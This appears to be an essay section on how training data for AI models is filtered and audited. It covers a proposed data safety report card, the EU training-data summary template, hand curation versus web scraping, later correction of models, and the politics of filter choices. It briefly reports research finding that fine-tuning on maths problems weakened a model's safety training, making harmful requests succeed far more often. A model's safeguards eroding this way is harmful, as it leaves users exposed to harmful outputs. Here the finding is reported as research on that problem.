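Maini and colleagues propose a "Data Safety Report Card" for every new dataset. It would show how the safety scores are distributed and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories appear. This would help reveal harmful content that a filter missed but not material it wrongly removed, so a dataset could get an excellent report card because its filter had removed every page about sexuality.

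### What the EU requires

Voluntary disclosure has declined, but companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union must now publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

The template has one short section on removing harmful material, where companies are asked for a "general description of measures taken" to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The examples given are blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Companies do not have to reveal details of their internal practices or trade secrets.

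A company could apparently meet this requirement by stating that it used a keyword list and a classifier. The template does not require the list, the threshold, the share of data removed or any error rates, overall or by group. The section does not cover racist or sexist content that is legal, or "data selection practices" such as those meant to make a model more capable. This second exclusion would seem to apply to most quality filters and CLIP filtering.

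Other parts of the template may help auditors a little. Companies must list the 10% of scraped web domains that supplied the most content, though small companies may list fewer. They must also describe the languages in the data, where applicable, and its demographic characteristics, where this information is relevant and readily available. The European Commission says these details may help other companies judge how diverse the data is. But the details describe only the data left after filtering, so auditors cannot tell from them what a filter removed.

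Before the Commission published the template, Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket reason for withholding information about training data. The Commission says it tried to balance openness against confidentiality and chose to protect the details of how companies curate their data.

The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

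### Repairing filters or replacing web scraping

Auditors disagree about whether better filters would be enough. Hong and colleagues recommend designing filters to include varied and non-stereotypical material about marginalised groups, testing them for bias and explaining the choices behind them. But they advise against using CLIP to filter any future dataset because, they argue, no neural network can guarantee the removal of child abuse images or intimate pictures shared without consent, and years of updating filters have not solved the problem.

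One improvement the researchers suggest is to drop all websites that a commercial service labels NSFW. Only about 5% of the pairs they sampled from these sites had explicit captions, but they did not check the images, so the filter's precision could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%. Its recall is also unknown because they read captions only from the labelled sites.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommend that developers carefully choose and document their data instead of taking in everything on the web, and collect no more than they can document. Someone would then be responsible for each source, and people who object to a decision would have someone to ask about it.

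The main objection to having people check the data is the amount of work. If they spent ten seconds on each of the 1.4 billion image-text pairs in DataComp-1B, the job would take nearly 2,000 people a full working year. Spending a minute on each of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix would take about 26,000 people a year. Curators can avoid most of this work by approving whole sources, as BigScience did, but then they will miss hateful pages within those sources.

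Developers also worry about losing data that makes models more capable. Korbak and colleagues argue that filtering out all undesirable text severely limits a model's abilities, and that a model should learn from such text without imitating it.

Another argument for accepting imperfect data is that developers can correct a model later. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change to the finished system that affects prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This is much cheaper than rebuilding a dataset, and it helps with the problem users see.

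But later correction has limits. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, using the labels throughout training reduced toxicity more than introducing them only for the last half or tenth. In Maini and colleagues' tests, harmful requests to an ordinary model that had already had safety training succeeded nearly four times as often after further training on maths problems. Correction also cannot supply missing knowledge. For example, instructing a model to show more varied people does not teach it what a landmark in Iran looks like.

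### Whose speech to protect

Any repair requires someone to decide which speech deserves protection, and that decision is political. Hong and colleagues accept that every filter reflects an ideology, but they object when developers treat quality as a natural property of the data, because this lets developers avoid responsibility for their choices.

A critic could say the same about the auditors, who choose which groups to check and which losses to count as harm. If someone redesigned a filter to keep more LGBTQ+ writing and remove more hostile claims about asylum seekers, some people would call it a correction and others taking sides in a political dispute. Even OpenAI's reweighting involved a choice, because it treated the balance of men and women in the unfiltered data as the standard.

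Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of affected groups about how training data represents them. This would bring in knowledge that developers lack, but the decisions would still be political, because members of a group often disagree. They may differ on whether to keep reclaimed slurs, for example, and someone still has to choose whom to consult. The researchers also acknowledge that people could misuse their findings to oppose measures against hate speech.

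The objection that changing a filter is a political choice also applies to keeping an existing filter or using none. A developer who keeps C4's word list, for example, has also chosen whose speech to exclude. That the choice is political is a better reason to publish it and let others choose differently than to leave the filters as they are.

Repairs to plain mistakes, such as taking "married to" off a list of hate speech, avoid the question altogether.
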